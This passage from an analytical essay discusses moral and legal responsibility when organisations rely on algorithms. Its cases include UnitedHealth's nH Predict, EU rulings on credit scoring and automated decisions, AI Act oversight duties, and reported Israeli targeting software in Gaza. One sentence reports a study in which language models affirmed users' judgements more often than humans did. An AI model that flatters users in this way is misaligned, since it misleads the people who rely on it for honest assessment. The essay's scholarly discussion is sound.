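An organisation can use a technology to make its own part in a decision harder to see. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, treat this as a distinct moral wrong. Roughly, an agent launders its agency when it meets five conditions:

1. It is morally responsible for some matter.
2. It gives a process or another person practical power over that matter.
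3. It presents the process or person as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. In doing so, it obscures its own causal part in what happens.
5. It therefore fails to account adequately for results that it is responsible for.

UnitedHealth is plainly responsible for whether its plans pay for the care they cover. It also presented the algorithm as reliable. One training document told case managers what to say if a nurse argued that a patient wasn't safe to leave: the projection was a "severity-adjusted" comparison with similar patients across the country. It then suggested asking, "Why would this patient be any different?" (A spokesperson said that the document was meant to draw out evidence from nursing homes.)

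The dispute is over how much practical power nH Predict had. Ross and Herman report that its estimate started the process and set the deadline for the coverage decision, and that staff risked discipline for departing from it. If that is right, nH Predict had considerable power even though a physician made the final decision. It had much less if medical directors judged each patient afresh.

UnitedHealth says that physicians decide and that the tool is only a guide, whereas an employer hiding behind a machine would say that the machine had decided. But the definition also allows for laundering through people, so UnitedHealth may still have obscured its own part. If the targets worked as former staff describe, the physician's signature hides the employer's influence better than an algorithm could, because patients expect a doctor's decision to be a judgement about them. Lynch used to tell angry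 families that she was only a messenger and that a physician had the final say, which gave them no way to guess that she had a 1% target.

Millam's daughter estimates that she made 100 phone calls to find out why payment had stopped and where her mother could go. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents patients in Wisconsin, said she often found the algorithm's report only after filing a complaint. naviHealth says it routinely shares the findings, if not the report, with doctors and patients. But a patient can be told her projected discharge date without learning that the reviewer's job depends partly on it.

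The published evidence therefore fits agency laundering quite well, but the charge depends on the disputed claim about power. If UnitedHealth can show that its physicians decided independently, it may have wrongly denied care without laundering its agency.

### Who owes the patient an answer

Walter's judge could rule on whether she needed more care. A patient whose case manager had a 1% target could also ask why the person reviewing her case stood to lose by agreeing with her. The case manager can't answer for that because she didn't set the target, but her employer can, and it should have to answer for taking away the case manager's independence as well as for the denial.

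The lawsuit gives this a practical form. In the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members paid premiums for a promised review process and would not have paid as much had they known that nH Predict would replace it. On this argument, a reviewer's judgement is part of what members bought. They would have the same complaint about a reviewer who was perfectly happy with her target and never wanted to depart from it. This is close to the reverse claim, since the reason for protecting the reviewer's autonomy is what the company owes the patient. The contract can't carry the whole argument, though. An insurer could delete the promise from next year's documents, and patients would still have a right to individual assessment under Medicare law. Nor has the court decided how much judgement a physician must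 exercise for the promise to count as kept. (European courts have faced a related question about credit scores.)

A defender of the grounding claim can agree that UnitedHealth should answer, because its managers chose the targets freely. The reviewer's accountability is harder for that view to explain. If she answers only to the extent that she decided autonomously, her duty to answer weakens as the threats against her increase. An employer could then reduce the number of people who had to answer to patients by threatening its staff more.

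Aristotle discussed a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody would do this in good weather, but the captain still chooses it, and the cargo's owner can ask him how bad the storm was. A case manager who recommends a denial she believes is wrong is in a similar position. The threat to her job may excuse her from much of the blame, especially if she has children to support and no other job offers. But she understands the decision far better than Ruth or the physicians with the failing AI did. She knows what condition the patient was in, what she recommended and what her manager said about it, and the threat doesn't make her account less useful to the patient.

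Whether the case manager should have stayed in her job depends on what she did there. Someone who recorded that a patient wasn't ready for discharge, pressed for more days of care and complained when a physician overruled her could do more for that patient than someone who had resigned. The employees who raised the alarm about antibiotics in 2021 can defend staying on these grounds. A case manager who stopped asking for more days can't, though she can point to how many refusals she received before giving up.

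The medical director owes a fuller explanation, because a denial requires his decision and he has the authority to refuse. Prashant Vaishnava, a former medical director at a similar company, told STAT that a reviewer is responsible for all the information in front of him, whether that is two pages or 300. If it turns out that medical directors also had targets or faced dismissal, they would be less to blame, but they would still owe the patient an answer about whether they had read her notes.

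Fear can also keep people from answering for their work afterwards. Most of the former employees who spoke to STAT asked not to be named because they feared professional or legal retaliation. Patients could read about the targets, but they couldn't find out who had reviewed their own cases or question them. The court's order partly changes this. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the company must give the plaintiffs the names and contact details of the medical directors and care coordinators involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class.

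## Credit scores and the European law on who decides

UnitedHealth answers its critics by saying that a physician makes every denial. In Europe, a similar answer could take a decision outside the main legal rule on automated decisions, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that sets safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can at least give her point of view, contest the decision and insist that a human intervene.

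The word "solely" seemed to leave a loophole, which Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* describes as a long-standing concern. If any human step were enough, a bank could have a clerk click "confirm" on every refusal and deny applicants these protections. Data protection authorities advised companies that they could not avoid the rule by inventing human involvement, and that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

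A Dutch case shows how a court can apply that idea. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes four Uber drivers who lost their accounts after the company's systems flagged them for suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the automated result. The court was in effect checking the reviewers' knowledge and control, and Uber had to prove that they had both.

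### The score that settled the loan

Article 22 is harder to apply when one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a private German company, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the estimates to lenders. It places each person in a group with similar characteristics and predicts that she will behave as the group did. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide whether such an estimate can itself be an automated decision.

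The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to intervene, so she went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing a score is an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

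The CJEU held that SCHUFA's credit scoring is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The article applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically. On the effects, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

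They also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because legally it would not have made a decision. The woman would be entitled to an explanation from the bank, but the bank couldn't give one, because a lender generally doesn't have the information.

After the judgment, an agency may produce such a score only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. Boardman and Lölfing point out in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that the agency is responsible for complying. The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

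### A decision that comes before the official one

In law, a loan decision can happen before the lender's employee opens the application. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes that it made no difference that people at the banks might have taken part, because they almost always followed the score when it was too low.

Douer and Meyer's measure of the human share in a decision helps to explain why the CJEU was right to concentrate on applicants with low scores. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fifth of applicants have a score that is too low and that the bank refuses 98% of them. It also refuses 30% of everyone else, for reasons of its own. Before you see an applicant's score, your uncertainty about the result is about 0.99 bits. After you see it, the uncertainty averages about 0.73 bits, so the bank's share is 0.73 / 0.99, or about 74%. That share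 is high because the bank uses its judgement about most applicants. For an applicant whose score is too low, only 0.14 bits of uncertainty remain, so the bank uses hardly any judgement in her case.

An employee at a bank that relies on credit scores sees an applicant's score but not what went into it, so she can't tell that it is wrong unless something in the application contradicts it. She may be free to approve a loan despite a low score, though the CJEU didn't discuss what would happen to her if she did. The court held the company that calculated the score responsible for it.

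A defender of the grounding claim can welcome this result, because the bank employee added almost no judgement of her own and the CJEU looked past her to SCHUFA, whose calculation had settled the matter. But as far as the ruling shows, nobody at SCHUFA had considered the applicant individually. The court chose SCHUFA because it was worried that the applicant would otherwise have no one who could explain the score, which is much closer to the reverse claim. It left open the possibility that the bank's refusal was also a decision under Article 22.

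Awkwardly, the ruling makes SCHUFA's duties depend on what its customers do with the score. If one bank follows the score automatically and another treats it as one factor among ten, the same calculation is a decision in the first case and perhaps not in the second. An applicant can't see which kind of bank she is dealing with. A bank might also tell its staff to depart from the score now and then, without reading any more of the file, so that the bank no longer appears to draw strongly on the score.

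If the caseworker's office suspends nearly every claimant with a fraud score above 80, the same reasoning suggests that the score is already the decision. But the CJEU was dealing with a gap that arises when one company produces the score and another uses it. The ruling therefore helps claimants less when an office runs its own software, because the office can't send them elsewhere for an explanation and a statute may authorise it to automate the decision.

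### What the affected person can find out

The SCHUFA judgment established who may have to explain a credit score but left open how much they have to explain. That question reached the CJEU in a dispute over a mobile phone contract. An operator had refused a customer because of a poor result in an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give the customer the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires, and another court then had to decide what the company should disclose.

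In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* adds that this information must be concise, intelligible and easy to access. Sending the customer the algorithm would not be enough, since few people could understand it. Telling them how far the result would have changed if their data had been different might be enough. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

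The judges connected the explanation to the customer's other rights, to give her point of view and to contest the decision, because she can't usefully do either without knowing why the company turned her down. The explanation therefore protects the affected person's competence. In the earlier cases, the decision-maker was usually the one who needed this sort of explanation.

Suppose a lender tells an applicant she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. If she has lived there for four, she can correct the record. If the record is right, she knows that waiting might help, but not why moving house should count against her or whether it predicts anything about people who moved for a better job. To challenge the rule itself, she would need to know something about how well it works for people like her, and a list of changes to her own data doesn't include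 that.

### Has Article 22 changed?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposal was still under discussion in mid-November 2026. At present, a company's argument that an automated decision is necessary for a contract is weaker if a human could have decided just as effectively. Turki explains that, under the proposal, the fact that a human could have made the decision would no longer be enough by itself to defeat the company's argument. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that Article 22 would stop being a prohibition with limited exceptions.

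The proposed change to Article 22 may not survive. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the member states' first compromise text appeared to remove it. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes the main GDPR amendments in that position without mentioning Article 22. The European Parliament still has to agree its own position before negotiations can start.

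Another part of the package, on the right of access to personal data, could matter as much to people who want to contest a decision. Uber drivers used this right to find out how the company's systems matched, priced and rated them. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec studied the proposal for the European Trade Union Institute by applying it to four past workplace cases. They concluded that employers could more easily refuse a request on the grounds that the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute. The institute is not neutral, and nobody knows how courts would interpret the new wording. But a driver who can't get the records will find it hard to show that no human looked at them.

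### What the AI Act requires of overseers

While the GDPR mainly protects the affected person, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns the people who oversee high-risk AI systems, which include most software for scoring people's creditworthiness. It requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The table lists five things overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and sorts them by the part of the decision-maker's position that they protect.

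| What overseers must be able to do | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for malfunctions | Competence | Whether a malfunction produces any sign they could notice |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Competence | Whether awareness changes what they do |
| Interpret the output correctly | Competence | Whether they have other evidence to compare it with |
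| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Control | What it costs them to do so |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | Control | Whether stopping helps anyone it has already harmed |

A separate rule covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

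Article 14 deals more fully with knowledge than with control, the two conditions for responsibility. It requires that an overseer be able to override the output, but does not explicitly require that she be able to do so without risking her job. Another provision requires the organisation using the system to give overseers competence, training, authority and the necessary support. A court could decide that an overseer lacks authority or support if her employer punishes her for overriding the output, but the text doesn't settle this.

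Authenticity receives even less attention. The item on automation bias doesn't cover a loan officer whose values have shifted after years of following a score, as Hallie's might. She might rarely disagree with the score, even if she used the override button whenever she did.

Clubic's *On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage* reports that an amendment already in force has delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

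### Two definitions of human involvement

Article 14 sets out what an overseer must be able to do, but it does not specify what she must have done for a decision to count as human. The United Kingdom and California have each tried to define this, in quite different ways.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can specify by regulation that particular kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful.

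California's privacy regulator requires a human reviewer to know how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision, to review and analyse the output together with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If a business lacks such a reviewer for a significant decision about matters such as loans, housing or jobs, it has to follow the rules on automated decision-making, generally from January 2027.

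California's definition covers two parts of competence, knowing how to read the output and weighing it, and one part of control, the reviewer's authority. The British definition mentions neither competence nor authority, although a court could read both into the word "meaningful". Like the SCHUFA judgment, its reference to profiling draws attention to how much the software left for a person to decide. Neither definition mentions authenticity, the time a reviewer has or the penalty for disagreeing.

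Ruth and Maya, the two caseworkers who accept every score, would probably both fail the Californian test. Maya has good reasons for trusting the system, but she doesn't analyse anything else in the claimant's file. Failing her seems right, because the claimant wants to know about his own case. The physicians who followed a failing AI would probably pass, because they could interpret its answers, had listened to the recordings and were free to disagree. A reviewer can therefore meet California's standard without being able to tell when the system is wrong. A British court might be able to take that inability into account, because the British test is worded more openly, but the open wording also gives companies less idea of what they have to provide.

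Both definitions have a more serious problem. Once a human is sufficiently involved, the affected person loses the special protections for automated decisions, including the rights to an explanation and a challenge, on the assumption that a competent person has already considered her case. Yet neither definition requires the reviewer to explain anything to her. The AI Act partly fills this gap in Europe. Someone adversely affected by a decision that relied on certain high-risk systems can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made it.

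### Does required oversight protect anyone?

In 2022, the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can then make matters worse by giving weak systems an appearance of legitimacy and letting agencies and suppliers blame front-line staff. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm in advance, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit the justification to public review.

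The evidence that reviewers miss errors strongly supports Green's criticism. An office that can't show its reviewers catch mistakes shouldn't offer them as a reason to trust the system. A defender of the AI Act can make two replies, though neither answers Green's point about evidence. The first is that the Act requires more than oversight, since suppliers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, control the quality of their data and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The second is that if an office removed its reviewers because they miss errors, any errors they do catch would go uncorrected, and claimants would be worse off.

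Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum argued in 2025 that anyone testing compliance with oversight requirements has an unattractive choice between checklists and experiments. A checklist is cheap and can confirm that an override button exists and that staff have been trained, but not that they oversee the system well. Experiments with real overseers could show this, but they take a lot of time and money, and their results may go out of date when the software or the staff change. The AI Act also doesn't specify how many errors an overseer has to catch.

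Modest tests are still worth running despite these problems. Like the benefits office, a bank could plant a few files with deliberately wrong scores. A regulator couldn't judge from this whether oversight is effective in general, but if the staff caught none of the errors, the bank could hardly claim that they were reviewing the scores.

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that Article 14 misleadingly suggests that good oversight depends mainly on how one person relates to one system. Drawing on research into professional expertise, she argues that people's ability to oversee a system comes largely from their relations with colleagues, developers and those affected by their decisions. A precise-looking score may discourage a professional from asking a colleague for a second opinion. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more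 often than humans did, and users preferred the models that did so. This is a better reason to worry about chatbots than about credit scores, which aren't tailored to the loan officer's views.

Banks's general argument does apply to credit scores. One loan officer who sees a strange refusal may put it down to chance. If she has lunch with two others who have seen the same thing, they may realise that the formula penalises people who have recently moved, and a developer could then check. Banks accepts that design features such as those in Article 14 can help, so her account adds to the law more than it competes with it. Her account is hard to turn into a rule, because no regulator can order colleagues to be frank with each other. Close colleagues can also encourage each other to defer to the score, especially in an office where everyone knows that the manager dislikes overrides. But an employer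 could at least set aside time for staff to compare difficult cases and give them a contact at the supplier.

### The affected person's own choices

Most of this work concerns the autonomy of the person who uses AI to make a decision. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that it usually neglects the person whose life the decision affects. A judge or caseworker may exercise excellent judgement while the person affected has no opportunity to understand, question or change what is happening.

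Ji takes the word "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for big decisions that change people, can't easily be reversed and leave them aware of the life they didn't choose. She contrasted opting with drifting, in which people enter a new life through inertia or circumstance. Ji argues that AI systems can make drifting look like opting. A system ranks the available paths or rates people's chances, and they apply, comply or don't appeal. From the outside they seem to have chosen, although the system has already determined which futures looked realistic to them.

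Suppose a couple want to buy a bakery. An online tool estimates their chance of getting a loan at 12%, so they never apply and take office jobs instead. No lender has refused them, so there may be no decision to contest and no loan officer to question, and even perfect human oversight at the bank would not help them.

Ji also finds that explanations of how to get a better result come too late. They take the person's goal as given, whether it is a loan, a job or a university place, and leave out how the person came to want it. The applicant who learns that she should have stayed at her address for three years may turn down a better job in another city to suit the formula. She would have more control over her score, but it's doubtful that she would be living more by her own values.

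The criticism applies better to the AI Act's rules on overseers than to the GDPR, which gives rights directly to the affected person. It also applies to some decisions much better than others. Little in a customer's life depends on a €10-a-month phone contract, so someone refused one mainly needs to know why. Banks, schools and parents have always shaped people's hopes by telling them what was realistic, so a discouraging estimate doesn't take away people's autonomy merely by influencing them. It would be more troubling if the tool presented its 12% estimate as a fact about the couple without mentioning how few bakeries were in its data.

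One of Ji's proposals is that when an AI-based path fails someone, those responsible should acknowledge and repair the alternatives it closed off. The law on explanations doesn't cover this. If a woman lost the flat she was about to buy because of a wrong score, correcting the score would not get her the flat. The GDPR allows people to claim compensation for damage caused by a breach, but she would have to prove the breach and the loss, and by then somebody else may be living in the flat.

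## Military targets proposed by software

A credit score can settle a loan before anyone at the bank opens the application. An officer who spends 20 seconds checking a proposed target may add as little to a decision to kill someone. In targeting decision support, software proposes people or buildings to attack and an officer approves or rejects each proposal. An autonomous weapon attacks without anyone approving the particular target. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, notes that the two work in similar ways until the attack itself, because both match incoming data against a stored profile of a target. (AWS stands for autonomous weapons systems.)

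The most detailed public reports concern the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. They describe two Israeli programs: the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which proposes buildings as targets, and Lavender, which proposes people.

### From phone records to a list of names

In an interview from September 2026, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak and the international lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock explain how they think Lavender works. They rely on journalists' reports and on what is technically plausible. Combined with the press reports, their account gives roughly these steps:

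1. The army gathers data on people in Gaza, including phone locations, calls, payments, drone footage and family ties.
2. The software receives the records of some confirmed militants and looks for other people whose records resemble theirs.
3. It gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100.
4. Someone sets a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a proposed target.
5. An officer checks the proposal.
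6. A second program, called "Where's Daddy?", follows the person and reports when he reaches his family home.
7. Commanders choose a weapon, weigh the expected civilian deaths and authorise the strike.

People therefore make choices well before the officer sees a name, such as deciding who counts as a confirmed militant. *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024) relays a claim that the training data included some civil defence workers, which could raise the scores of other people who live and work as they do. The technique in step 2 also starts without any examples of confirmed civilians, so the army can't find out how often the software mistakes civilians for militants unless people check a sample by hand.

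Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) reports that the organisation described methods that can link someone to an armed group through shared chat groups or frequent changes of phone and address, though it couldn't establish exactly what data Lavender uses. People who have fled their homes several times change their address each time and may have to borrow a relative's phone.

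Rehak says that on days when the army had hit every listed target and still had planes available, it lowered the threshold until it had enough new names. This would have made any known error rate out of date. Suppose 10% of 37,000 listed people are there by mistake, and a lower threshold adds 10,000 more people, 40% of them by mistake (the last two figures are invented). The error rate for the whole list rises to about 16%, but an officer reviewing one of the new names faces a 40% risk that it is a mistake and may still believe the risk is 10%. An outdated accuracy figure misled the physicians with the failing AI in much the same way.

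### The officers' account and the army's reply

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes Abraham's finding that officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not have to examine the intelligence behind a name. Their check mostly confirmed that the target was a man. One officer quoted in TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza* spent 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day, and "had zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

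The officers also said that an internal check had found that about one in ten identifications was wrong. Two of them alleged that early in the war the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied much of this in a statement to the Guardian. It said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the "system" in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that being listed there does not make someone an approved target. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm for each strike. In June 2024 the IDF described the Gospel in similar terms, saying that it points analysts to possible targets, which they must then investigate and an authorised officer must approve.

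Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the two accounts partly agree. In both, software does the initial screening and a person then approves the target, and they differ mainly on how much analysis happens in between. On that point they could both be accurate, because the IDF describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. But the accounts conflict on what the software does, because a database that only cross-references reports would not score nearly everyone in Gaza.

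Later reporting supports parts of the officers' account. In a report carried by the NZ Herald and based on interviews with more than a dozen people, some who knew the army's practices said it had greatly increased the number of civilian deaths it would accept, and some thought automation had made this easier by producing so many targets. Former intelligence staff told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz in 2026 that the army had loosened its limits dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*.

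Most articles about the 20-second reviews repeat Abraham's investigation, so the evidence for them is thinner than the number of articles suggests. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* provides some separate support, citing an Israeli intelligence source who told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". But nobody outside the army has audited the error rate, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

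### What an officer can learn in 20 seconds

If the officers' account is accurate, the reviewer saw the name of a man the software had marked and was not required to find out why. It is unclear from the reports what consequences a reviewer would have faced for rejecting a name. TRT World describes commanders who demanded a constant supply of targets, so a reviewer who rejected many names would presumably have had to explain the rejections.

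The number of names doesn't fully explain why the reviews were so short. An officer who approved 60 names a day would have spent 20 minutes on them in total. Fifty reviewers working eight hours every day could have spent 20 minutes on each of the 37,000 names in about a month. Twenty minutes might still be too little to establish that someone is a fighter, and intelligence staff had other work, but the army could have assigned more people or approved fewer targets.

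The reviewer also had an unusual kind of knowledge. There was no failure signal to show which names were wrong, but anyone who believed the internal check knew that some were. If each name has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that a batch of 50 contains no mistakes is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

An officer who approved all 50 could be about 99.5% sure that at least one was a mistake, without knowing which. Confirming that each target was a man would catch only the mistakes that involved women. Whether the officer meets the epistemic condition for responsibility therefore depends on whether it is applied to a single approval or to a day's work. The officer may not have known that a particular man was a civilian, but could have known that reviewing names in this way would eventually put a civilian on the list for attack.

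### Tracking and tracing

Many governments and campaigners want weapons to remain under "meaningful human control". In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define the term. They proposed two conditions, building on Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control, in which the process behind an action must respond to reasons.

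The first condition, tracking, requires the whole system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible because of their role.

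A 20-second approval does badly on tracking. Suppose a Gaza ambulance driver phones hundreds of people and often changes his handset, so his records resemble a militant's. His job is a decisive reason not to attack him, unless he is also a fighter. If the software doesn't take his job into account and the officer checks only that he is a man, his job can't change the result. If Rehak is right about the threshold, whether the driver is on the list may also depend on how many aircraft are free that day, which has no bearing on whether he is a fighter.

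This account of control depends on whose reasons are relevant. If a commander's wishes were enough, the system could be said to have tracked its commanders' reasons very well, because they wanted many targets quickly and got them. Even a ruthless commander would have perfect control over a system that carried out those wishes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid this by referring to moral reasons, but people then have to agree on what those are before they can test for control. The laws of war provide at least a minimum, since they require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians.

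Tracing is easier to satisfy. The officer who described their role as a stamp of approval seems to have understood it well. Even if none of the reviewers understood the software, a commander who knew its error rate and set the threshold might satisfy the condition. Tracing requires only one such person, so a military could meet it even if every individual approval were a formality.

A decision can also satisfy tracing and still be terrible. Two of the veterans who spoke to Haaretz described a strike on the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023, which targeted a Hamas commander in a tunnel. The army didn't know which building he was under, so it decided to bring down several that still had people in them. It calculated that about 100 people would be killed or wounded and referred the decision to the chief of staff. One veteran said the army later realised the death toll was around 250. Nobody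 in this account was deferring to software, and the senior people involved knew roughly what they were about to do, but that doesn't settle whether the strike was justified.

### Mistakes that nobody intended

A mistaken strike is often not a crime, as the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller notes in a 2023 article defending autonomous weapons, which Bo answers. A soldier who attacks a vehicle sincerely believing that it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, even if it turns out to be full of civilians. Nor does a soldier whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller concludes that the responsibility gap is not new, and that autonomous weapons would be a problem only if they made it larger. He expects them to make it smaller, because machines don't get frightened or angry and should misidentify fewer targets.

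Bo agrees that mistaken strikes usually go unpunished because criminal law is directed mainly at intended harm, but she denies that this is inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison between human and machine mistakes. Militaries publish few statistics on human error, and an accuracy rate from one sample may not hold in the next battle. Deciding whether an attack is lawful also requires judging its context, not just recognising what kind of object or person is there.

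Bo's main objection is that people and machines now make mistakes together. A person labels the data, a program learns from the labels, and an officer trusts the result. Bo uses the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik's idea of a forced error, which a human commits but which earlier faults in the system made inevitable. The Haaretz testimony supports her doubts about comparing people with machines. One veteran said that reservists who had never worked in intelligence joined the targeting directorate and marked people as targets for displaying Hamas symbols on Facebook. A human analyst working like that is not obviously better than Lavender, and the analyst's labels could also be used to train the next version of the software.

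Heller's argument is also weak because it compares error rates but leaves out the number of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in its May 2021 operation the machine produced 100 in a day. Suppose 20% of the human analysts' targets were wrong and 10% of the machine's (both figures are invented). The analysts would make ten mistakes a year and the machine ten a day. The army wouldn't necessarily attack all of those targets, and Heller could fairly say that a commander decides how many to attack. But in that case the software's accuracy alone doesn't show that civilians are safer.

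Bo expects lawyers to rely less on direct intent and more on what a person knew or could foresee, and to pay more attention to failures of supervision. In the case of the officer with the batch of 50 names, no prosecutor could prove an intention to kill a civilian, and it would be hard to prove what the officer knew about any one name. A crime of recklessness, which punishes people for taking unjustified risks, would fit much better, because the officer knew the risk and approved the names without a real check.

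Recklessness would fit the people above the officer at least as well, since they may have known about the error rate and still allowed such reviews, and they had more power to change them. Bo worries that courts will instead blame operators, as the public has often done after plane crashes, making them a moral crumple zone. All of this remains a prediction, because when she wrote in 2025, nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

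### Does the commander already answer?

Many soldiers think it is already settled who is accountable. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* states that "all responsibility for the mission remains with the commander", whatever machines they use. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler defends this view with the example of a navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew's negligence causes a collision with another ship. The navy removes her from command because she was responsible for building a crew that could sail safely without her. Filler compares a commander who trusts an algorithm without questioning it to one who orders an attack based on an unverified report.

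Filler distinguishes accountability from traceability. A system is traceable if someone can use its logs and the history of its data to reconstruct how it reached an output. Accountability requires a person, such as a commander, who must answer for what happened. An audit trail can provide evidence against that person but can't replace them. Filler also thinks AI could make it easier to hold people to account, since a software log of the options evaluated and rejected can be more complete than a tired officer's memory.

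A 20-second approval could be fully traceable if the log contained the man's score, the threshold that day, the officer's identity and the time of each click. That information would make people accountable, in Bovens's sense, only if some forum could use it to question them. The log must also record results accurately. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu* summarises a newer investigation by +972, which claims that the army recorded everyone it killed on the algorithm's recommendation as a terrorist. TRT Haber, a Turkish state broadcaster, is openly hostile to Israel (its headline calls the army genocidal), and the claim needs confirmation. If it is true, even complete records could never reveal a mistaken identification.

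The captain's case supports the reverse claim. She answers for the collision because of her post, even though she made no decision about it, which gives her a strong reason to train her crew and check on them. Her duty is close to strict answerability, except that the navy can do more than ask her for an explanation. But losing a command is much less severe than a criminal conviction, and the same reasoning doesn't justify sending her to prison.

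Criminal law uses "command responsibility" in a narrower sense. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, commanders can be guilty of crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This requires an underlying crime, and if the officer who approved the strike made an honest mistake, there may not have been one. The duty Filler describes covers mistaken strikes, but the criminal doctrine may not, so anyone who says that command responsibility closes the gap should specify which they mean.

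Even the wider duty depends on somebody enforcing it. According to TRT Haber's summary, the IDF had examined only about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of strikes by August 2026, and no senior officer had faced trial. The IDF says it thoroughly investigates exceptional incidents. Some of the cases may concern lawful attacks, and the number of trials alone doesn't show how many there should have been. But the families of people killed by mistake have had very little chance to question anyone.

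### Control over how choices are framed

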